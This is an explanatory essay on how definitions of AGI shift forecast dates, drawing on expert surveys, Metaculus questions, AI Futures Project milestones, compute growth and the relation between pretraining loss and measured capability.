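If two people agree on everything a system can do, at what price and with how much supervision, but disagree about whether it is AGI, they are disagreeing about a word. Most disputes about manual work, cost and the median worker are of this kind, and people can end them by using more specific terms, as Legg does with "minimal" and "full". The argument over Astra in September was probably largely about the word too. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay said current systems still fail at some basic tasks. Legg and Hassabis direct the institute with James Manyika. Huang could have accepted the essay's point without withdrawing his claim, since he hadn't said which tasks mattered.

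Other disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same vocabulary. One is whether intelligence is a collection of abilities or a single capacity to learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues measure a collection. Legg had taken the other approach in 2007, when he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Todd recounts in *Do we already have AGI?*. They expressed it as a sum over every task that a computer could simulate:

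intelligence = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

*V* is the agent's expected performance on a task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, so a task that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. No particular score corresponds to human level, so the scale has no natural threshold for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the score in principle to define progress in AI, including progress beyond human level.

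If intelligence is mainly a single capacity, an AI that becomes much better at mathematics should soon become better at most other things, but if it is a collection of abilities, an AI can improve greatly at mathematics while its memory score stays at zero. GPT-5's scores and the proofs of 2026 seem to fit the second view better.

That pattern also weakens the case for using tests designed for people to assess AI. An employer can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove a hard theorem, for example, can almost always learn to run an office calendar, so an employer needn't check. But an AI's good result on a test of one ability may be little evidence of its other abilities, so an employer needs to check those too.

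*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) doubts that people are a sensible standard for AGI. It questions whether humans are truly general, calls AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form, and argues that AI should specialize. People do look like specialists when measured against every task a computer could simulate. They are good at the problems their ancestors faced and at others they can adapt those skills to. But comparing AI with people, however narrow they are, still makes sense for AGI forecasts, because these are mostly about what happens to human work and institutions.

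The disagreement that affects forecasts most is over whether discovery requires abilities that ordinary thinking doesn't. If inventing a theory like general relativity just takes more of the same abilities, a system that meets Legg's lower threshold should meet Hassabis's fairly soon afterward. If it takes something extra, the gap could last many years. The proofs of October and November are evidence that AI can do some exceptional work before it can do all ordinary work. But they come from mathematics, where software such as Lean can check every step, and nobody has an equivalent for deciding whether a new theory of physics is worth pursuing.

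## How the choice of definition moves the forecast date

The clearest evidence that wording can move an AGI date by decades comes from an autumn 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. The researchers asked when machines would outperform people at everything, and randomly assigned respondents a question about either tasks or occupations. The combined answers reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Most people who cite the survey give only the 2047 date.

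### All tasks and all occupations

The tasks question, which 1,714 people answered, set the threshold at the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupations question, which went to 774 people, defined a job as "fully automatable" once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" as the point when this was true of every job. Both questions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

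Read literally, the tasks threshold should be reached at about the same time as the jobs threshold, or later. A job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. According to *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, an analysis by a former employee of AI Impacts, which ran the survey, Grace had meant "task" broadly enough to include whole occupations. That would make the tasks threshold slightly harder to reach, yet researchers in 2023 expected it 69 years sooner. The gap was about 75 years in the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported, and 104 years in 2022.

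Part of the explanation may be that many researchers had no settled view to report. Half of them received a list of years and gave a probability for each, while the other half received probabilities and gave years. For the tasks question, this change of format alone moved the combined 50% date from 17 years away to 34. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median raw answers:

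| Question | When asked for the year of a 50% chance | When asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 years away | 50% within 40 years |
| All occupations | 70 years away | 10% within 50 years |

The format clearly matters, but it can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, which is large in both columns.

The questions also differed in ways the survey wasn't designed to test. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This could explain the gap only if many researchers noticed the phrase and expected a catastrophe to set AI back by decades. Some respondents may have considered adoption when they read "automation of labor", despite the instruction not to. 80,000 Hours suggests that they pictured a world where AI does everything better but people still work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood.

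Grace and colleagues also wondered whether respondents had included manual work under occupations but not under tasks. Their data give some reason to doubt this. Before answering, people in the occupations group named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. If respondents had seen robotics as the main obstacle, many more would probably have named manual jobs such as electrician.

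A better explanation is that the examples affected how hard respondents imagined the work to be. People in the tasks group had just given dates for four fairly narrow tasks, drawn from a list of 39 that included folding laundry. People in the occupations group had just thought about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who takes "every task" to mean "everything like folding laundry" will give an earlier date than someone who has just imagined replacing a surgeon. The former AI Impacts employee also thought the answer probably lay in what people imagine a "task" to be, and proposed checking whether respondents who happened to receive harder example tasks gave later dates for all tasks.

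*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that lowered the threshold from every task to more than 90% of economically relevant ones, and required AI to beat only the median person paid to do them. The median date was 2060, just one year earlier than the 2016 survey's date for every task, though the lower threshold should have made a larger difference.

Adamczewski found that researchers' opinions about occupations split into two camps, which makes the figure of 2116 less reliable than it looks. Asked about 2080 or 2100, many researchers gave probabilities close to 0% and many others gave probabilities close to 100%. The median falls between the camps, in a year that few researchers had in mind. Adamczewski prefers to merge the answers to both questions, which gives a median of 2073. A single number stops people from quoting whichever date suits them, but merging makes sense only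 if the two questions measured the same thing.

Definitions can also change when later work restates them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap but describes the tasks threshold as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That standard is far easier than the one Grace and colleagues used, so the gap would not surprise a reader of the review.

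### Newer surveys

AI Impacts has started a fourth survey. In the meantime, the best recent data come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The panel's unusually precise definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as human labor, so an AI accountant that costs $600 to do work a human would do for $60 would not qualify.

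The institute's summary gives the experts' median as 2050, but that date has a condition attached. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% turns these into overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date by which AGI is as likely as not is therefore around 2057. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

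In most respects this definition is easier to meet than "every task better and more cheaply". It leaves out manual work and allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks and to be expensive. The forecast date is still later, even though the panel answered after two and a half years of rapid progress. The two surveys had different respondents, and who answers evidently matters as much as the definition they are given. The wording also varies within the same announcement, where a footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

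A subtler problem had arisen the year before, when the institute asked what percentage of panelists would judge, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment on its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

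In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Dean and Lifland (2025) surveyed 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. The median date for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which is 17 years earlier than the date in the 2023 survey. The word "cognitive" removes robots from the question, and this must account for some of the difference, but people who volunteer for a survey on AI progress probably also expect more progress.

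### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus allows a cleaner comparison because it asks a similar crowd about two definitions. Its stronger question sets four conditions, including assembling a model Ferrari. The weaker one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), also sets four, but none involves robotics. A single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

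Both questions were still open between July and October 2026, when Metaculus gave these forecasts:

| Question | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| Stronger | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

So the choice of definition moves the median by just over three years and the 75% date by seven.

Forecasters still expected to wait until 2027 for a "weakly general" system months after an OpenAI model had disproved a famous mathematical conjecture, partly because of the definition's detailed conditions. For example, the system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, and no developer has much reason to train a model that way. Requiring one system to meet several conditions also delays the date. If each of four conditions has an 80% chance of being met by 2030, and they are independent,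 the chance of meeting all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the same advances would satisfy all of them, the chance could be as high as 80%.

The weaker question's median moved from February 2027 in mid-2025 to June 2028 in Metaculus' figures for June 2026, and then back to September 2027. Its definition hasn't changed, so forecasters changed their minds or different people were forecasting. The stronger question's median was 2033 in February 2026 and later moved to November 2030.

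80,000 Hours considers the stronger definition too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, but also too lax because it doesn't require the system to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea. The exams, the programming problems and the two-hour conversation are all short, and assembling the car means following instructions.

The two faults shift the date in opposite directions, and they don't cancel out. Someone who wants to know when AI will replace office workers can't tell whether November 2030 is too late, because the definition includes robotics, or too early, because it leaves out long projects.

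Another Metaculus forecast shows how much the robotics requirement might matter. Forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI. Added to the September 2027 median for weak AGI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the system that builds the car. The forecasts may simply be inconsistent, since only 357 people answered the superintelligence question and medians don't add up exactly. But both can be sensible if forecasters think superintelligence might arrive before the robotics needed to build the car.

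### A series of milestones

The AI Futures Project largely avoids these problems by forecasting a series of milestones instead of "AGI". Most of the milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) compare AI with a specific group of people. The table adds dates from two later updates, one from November and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August. Both updates assume that developers don't deliberately slow down.

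| Milestone | What it means | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | August 2026 medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A developer would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI | November 2026: likely during 2027 |
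| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI is ahead of a developer's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one | – |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | November 2026: 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks | December 2025 (Lifland): 60% chance within three years of AC |

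A Superhuman AI Researcher must be able to code, so the November forecast implies that Lifland's date for the Automated Coder also moved, from 2030 to 2027 or earlier. The project's main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The gap between milestones has changed even more than the dates. In April 2025 Lifland expected AI to beat the best human coders in 2030 and simply added a year to get a date for TED-AI. By January 2026 he expected the Automated Coder in 2032 and TED-AI at about the start of 2035, a gap of two to three years. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a better-than-even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and close to an even chance of TED-AI by then. On that forecast, choosing one of these milestones over the other as the definition of "AGI" moves the date by months.

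A single date would also hide how forecasters differ. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's first update of 2026, one forecaster said he expected the Automated Coder somewhat earlier than Lifland did and TED-AI somewhat later. They disagree about how hard it is to get from the first milestone to the second, so neither has "shorter timelines" overall.

A precise milestone can also go into a calculation. In August Lifland and colleagues described a simple model based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

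months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The project's full model uses a stricter definition, with a required uplift of 32, which adds less than four months.

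When a quantity grows exponentially, raising the threshold on the same scale adds little time. Requiring a different ability, such as research judgment or dexterity, can add years, because progress in coding may be a poor guide to when AI will acquire it. Whether AI must match 90% or 99% of professionals may change the forecast by a few months, while including physical work adds a decade. The AI Futures Project faces the same difficulty. Its model mainly tracks abilities that matter for AI research. To forecast TED-AI, the project has to convert these into general abilities, and it calls this conversion "very rough".

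### Separating disagreements about words from disagreements about facts

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, have the same beliefs about when AI will be able to do four kinds of work. The numbers in this example are invented.

| AI can do | Ana's median | Ben's median |
|---|---|---|
| All coding | 2028 | 2028 |
| All AI research | 2029 | 2029 |
| All remote work | 2031 | 2031 |
| All manual work | 2036 | 2036 |

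Ana runs a software company and uses "AGI" for AI that can do all coding. Ben uses it only for AI that can also do manual work. When a journalist asks them when AGI will arrive, Ana says 2028 and Ben says 2036. The journalist reports that experts disagree by eight years, although Ana and Ben would give the same odds for every event in the table.

Matching dates can be just as misleading when forecasters define AGI differently. Suppose Carla says 2031 because she expects AI to do all remote work by then, and Dev says 2031 because he expects it to do all manual work by then. If Dev expects AI to do all remote work by 2027, their matching dates hide a four-year disagreement about when that will happen, which is what most office workers care about.

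People can find out which kind of disagreement they have in four steps:

1. Each writes down a definition and settles the details that respondents in the surveys seem to have filled in for themselves: whether manual work counts, what price is acceptable, whether the system has to be in use or merely possible, and whether it counts if a company keeps it secret.
2. They check that their dates have the same probability attached, since one person's 50% date can easily be later than another's 25% date.
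3. Each gives a date for the other's definition as well as their own.
4. They compare dates under each definition separately. Any difference that remains is about facts, and they look for the earliest event on which it would show.

For example, Eva forecasts AGI in 2030, meaning AI that can do remote work, and Finn forecasts it in 2040, meaning AI that can do manual work too. When they swap definitions, Finn gives 2033 and Eva gives 2036. They disagree by three years about remote work and by four when manual work is included. The other six or seven years of their original ten-year gap came from using different definitions.

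The same method works on published forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, while the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The project's forecast is earlier even though its definition is generally harder to meet. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks would also beat professionals at the 90th percentile, so it would meet the institute's definition except perhaps on price and commercial availability. Those requirements might add a few years, but hardly two decades. Some of the remaining gap may come from timing, since the experts answered in the spring and the project wrote in November, but most of it seems to come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

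An earlier milestone can test these forecasts before 2050. The same experts expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2030, and the superforecasters said 2028. Anyone who expects AI to replace the world's best researchers in 2027 must expect this milestone much sooner. If AI reaches it in early 2027, the experts' date for AGI will be hard to defend. If AI hasn't reached it by the end of 2028, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have been badly wrong.

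### Whether AGI is worth forecasting at all

Some people would go further and stop forecasting AGI. They can point to cases like "AGI 2027", the last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The prediction comes with no definition, and in a Korean essay, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks whether anyone will be able to score it. Benaich is more careful than most forecasters. He grades his predictions every year, and when a prediction has several conditions, he requires all of them to be met, not just the easiest. But Lee observes that nobody can apply that rule to a prediction without conditions.

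Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case against the idea in *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil in spring 2025. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and which changed the world at once. They argue that no level of AI ability has special significance, and that the economic effects will take decades because companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganize, and governments have to write rules. Electricity, computers and the internet also spread slowly after the technology worked.

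Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that every kind of definition fails. The definition in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world more than the AI system. For instance, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run experiments on people, so no laboratory test can settle it. Definitions based on how a system works internally, such as whether it truly understands, are almost impossible to check. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to train for the tests. They conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of it should not change anyone's plans.

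Others object to the word's influence on research. In a 2025 position paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that AGI should not be the field's guiding goal, partly because the term makes people who want different things appear to agree. They urged researchers to state more specific goals. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects.

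Huang's and Brockman's declarations in September 2026 fit their argument fairly well, because no payments between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on AGI by then. Altman has called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to *Why there is no AGI*.

Slow adoption is a reason not to treat a forecast date for AGI as the date when unemployment rises or growth takes off. But it is still useful to know when the abilities will exist, because some of their uses need little adoption. A developer that automates its own research, for example, doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganize.

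One reply is that a vague threshold can still mark a real change. Nobody can name the minute when day becomes night, but a forecast that it will be dark by nine is useful. Whether the same is true of AGI depends on how far apart the dates for reasonable definitions are, compared with the forecaster's uncertainty about the date for any one of them. In August 2026 Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a dispute over definitions that moves the date by two or three years is minor by comparison. The same dispute would matter a great deal to Kokotajlo, whose range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030. The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 would outweigh almost any forecaster's uncertainty.

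Different definitions would give similar dates if AI began to improve itself quickly, but the two sides disagree about whether it would, which is a question of fact. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that automating AI research would speed it up without limit, because data, computing capacity and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas would hold it back. They admit that they could be wrong, and that such self-improvement could cause abrupt changes even if most of the economy adapted slowly. They want early warning systems for it, but object that definitions of AGI don't capture it, because a system could meet them while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting them.

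That complaint is a good argument for replacing the word "AGI" with milestones, which people can use without deciding which one counts as AGI. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone describes what Kapoor and Narayanan want people to watch for, and the AI Futures Project chose it partly because the project's model behaves differently from that point on. Someone who cares about employment would need other milestones, such as the share of remote jobs that AI can do at a competitive price, and someone who runs a factory would need one about robots.

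Milestones can also be hard to verify. Anyone can watch a robot build a model car, but the Automated Coder milestone depends on whether a company would keep its engineers or its AI if it had to give up one, and no company is likely to face that choice. Only insiders could make a good guess at the answer. A developer could pass this milestone and the next one without telling anybody.

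## What a planned training run reveals about future capability

A developer might pass a milestone such as the Automated Coder in secret, but it can't hide a gigawatt data center for long. Forecasters who distrust what companies say about AGI can therefore start from what those companies buy and build. They have to infer chips from money or power, then the compute of one training run, effective compute, test scores, useful work and finally AGI, each from the one before. The chances multiply, as with Metaculus's four conditions, so if these six steps were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all six would hold only 26% of the time.

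### From money to a training run

Anthropic's commitments of roughly $800 billion don't determine how much computing capacity it will have at a given time. If a gigawatt of AI computing capacity rents for $12 billion a year, the money would pay for about 13 gigawatts if spent over five years, or fewer than seven if spent over ten. Power connections and chip deliveries can also be delayed. The total could grow too, since Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more than it has ordered.

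Turning a gigawatt into operations takes a few more assumptions. Say that a one-gigawatt site holds 500,000 chips, that each can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the training software gets 40% of that in practice. The site then performs 5 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second, or about 4 × 10²⁷ in 100 days, roughly 200 times the training compute of GPT-4. (A developer can also raise the count without buying anything, by training with less precise numbers, which chips process faster.)

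Real training runs have been far smaller than this. In October 2025 Anthropic said that a deal with Google would bring it well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. But most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed this in December, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The imaginary site could do 10²⁶ operations in just over two days. Anyone who assumed Anthropic would devote a gigawatt to a single run for 100 days would have overestimated the size of most of its runs by a factor of 40 or more.

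Developers use computing power to serve customers and to run many experiments before they commit to a large training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 computing budget on research and development, and that the final training runs of released models made up less than half of that spending. Chips that arrive late in 2026 also can't have trained a model that came out that spring. Anthropic's runs in 2027 could therefore be much larger than McCandlish's figure suggests.

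### Growth of about ten times a year

The raw compute of the largest training systems has grown about twelvefold every two years since 2022. The square root of 12 is about 3.5, so that is 3.5 times a year. Better algorithms multiply it. If they triple the value of each operation every year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year:

| | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
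| Raw compute | 3.5 times | 12 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency (assumed) | 3 times | 9 times |
| Effective compute | 10.4 times | 108 times |

The tripling is the less certain number. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is close to tripling efficiency each year. Their 95% interval, however, ran from five to 14 months. Effective compute would grow about 18-fold a year at the fast end and sixfold at the slow end, and an observer couldn't tell which from the outside of the data center.

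Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 already assumes that raw compute will grow twelvefold by the end of 2028, and a developer announces a system twelve times as large for that date. The announcement makes a shortfall slightly less likely, but the forecaster learns nothing else from it, because the increase, large as it sounds, only matches the trend already assumed.

Even a real surprise should change a forecast less than it might seem to. If the developer announced a system 24 times as large, that would be twice the forecast size. Effective compute that grows tenfold a year doubles in about three and a half months, so the forecaster should bring forward the dates that depend on it by three or four months at most.

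The same announcement matters more to someone who expects the trend to slow. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown could come soon because of limits on chip production, investment and energy. Suppose another forecaster expects the largest training systems to reach two gigawatts in 2028 and five only at the end of 2030. Five gigawatts of future chips would provide about twelve times the raw compute of a gigawatt system built in 2026, so this forecaster expects twelvefold growth to take four years. Each year, raw compute would multiply by only 1.9 and effective compute by 5.6. A credible plan to finish the five-gigawatt system by the end of 2028 would put the developer almost nine months ahead of that forecast in effective compute.

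Forecasts of this kind have changed a lot in response to new data on growth. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an influential attempt to predict AGI from compute, originally gave a date of 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that, with the new data, the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### What scaling laws predict

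Forecasts most often go wrong at the next step, from effective compute to what the model can do, even though this step has the best mathematics. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of success with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

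A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to compute:

loss = *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ + *c*

*C* is training compute, and *c* is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from small runs, then insert the compute planned for the large run. If *b* is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the avoidable loss.

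The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how well a developer can predict a model's performance from smaller training runs. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss on code the model had not seen. The prediction was very accurate, though it used only runs with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, using runs with at most a thousandth of its compute.

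The GPT-4 Technical Report acknowledged that other abilities were still hard to predict. In one test, models judge whether a bet was sensible given what the person knew beforehand, regardless of the result. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on this test, but GPT-4 did very well.

Simple arithmetic explains some of the surprises. If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, it succeeds about 8% of the time at 95% reliability per step and about 61% of the time at 99%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Few people know in advance how many steps a useful task has or how reliable each must be.

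More recent research has not solved the problem. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) collected earlier attempts to predict test scores from smaller models and found that the scores followed a predictable pattern only 39% of the time. Small changes to the experiment could change the pattern completely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) had more success with reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices on problems and a grader rewards good answers. It used the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run to predict the rest. But it predicted success on new problems of the kind the model was practicing, which is much easier than predicting whether the model can run a research project.

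### Loss and ability in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. The middle column below converts each figure into the probability the model typically gives to the correct token.

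| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities" |

The first three rows are history and the last is a forecast. A 2022 chatbot and a system that does important new mathematics differ by ten percentage points, and no one could have predicted that difference in ability from the loss figures alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki may be right that something important happens near 0.7, but no one can tell from the curve what it will be.

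Loss is also blind to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer made this point when he published his own company's figures two weeks later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but noted that it does not depend on the second stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports his comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal capability index:

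| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made o1 and o3 by training base models to reason, largely through reinforcement learning. Both o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score 15 to 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. Anthropic saw the same pattern in three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical loss.

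In 2026 the two measures diverged the other way, with loss falling faster while two indexes of capability showed no matching change in trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered the hypothesis on 5 December that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. For now, forecasters shouldn't infer from the faster fall in loss that capability is also rising seven times as fast.

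The loss measurements also have problems. OpenAI measured loss on a small set of code from its own codebase, and after GPT-4 it changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can alter the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubted but could not rule out. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels.

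### The compute that AGI would need

Even someone who knew exactly how a planned model would score on tests would still have to estimate how much useful work it could do and how close it would be to AGI. Epoch AI tried leading models on its own staff's tasks and showed that high scores can overstate how useful a model is for real work. Estimating how close a model is to AGI depends on how much effective compute AGI requires, which nobody can measure before AGI exists. Older forecasts estimated that requirement from the human brain, while the AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's time horizons.

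Estimates of the compute required for AGI have much larger errors than estimates of any data center's size. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by about a year. If growth slows to 5.6 times a year, the same error moves it by 16 months. Uncertainty of a factor of 10,000 in the requirement makes the date uncertain by four years or more. Learning that a developer's next system will be twice as large as expected resolves three or four months of that uncertainty.

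In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, more than half of the progress toward AGI comes from software, so data centers contribute less than people tend to assume.

### Claude-Next, Orion and GPT-5

Three well-known plans show where the chain has broken. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a document in which Anthropic asked investors to fund a model provisionally called "Claude-Next". The model was to be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day and would cost a billion dollars over 18 months. Anthropic estimated that training it would take around 10²⁵ operations.

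The company never released a model of that name. By October 2024, when the 18 months ended, it had released Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All were better than anything available in April 2023, but nobody can tell whether they were ten times more capable, because the plan specified no test. TechCrunch wrote that 10²⁵ operations was several orders of magnitude more than the biggest models of the time had used, but GPT-4, released three weeks earlier, had used about twice that many. The billion-dollar figure was also a poor guide to the size of a run. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

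OpenAI had more trouble with Orion, which was one of the internal names of GPT-4.5, according to Thompson (2024). The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5, that Microsoft had expected it around mid-2024, and that at least two large training runs had fallen short of researchers' hopes. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described it as OpenAI's "largest and best model for chat yet" and a step forward in scaling up pretraining.

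The scaling law held for GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than GPT-4o, meaning that it predicted text better. It also scored ten points higher on Anthropic's index. But the product was a disappointment. OpenAI's earlier model o1 scored higher still without a better base model, and in April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many tasks.

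The model that finally got the name GPT-5 came out in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Greenblatt thought its base model probably wasn't substantially better than its predecessors', and OpenAI's figures later supported him. Mowshowitz noted that the figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

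Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements both times on the tests people cared about in each period. Someone who predicted in 2023 that much larger pretraining runs would produce a far better model by 2025 would have correctly predicted the improvement but been wrong about its cause.

Greenblatt had thought large training runs might bring unusually fast progress in 2025. When they brought no very large jumps, he cut his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and his probability for 2033 from 50% to 45%. The revision was reasonable given what he knew, but by April 2026 he had more than reversed it.

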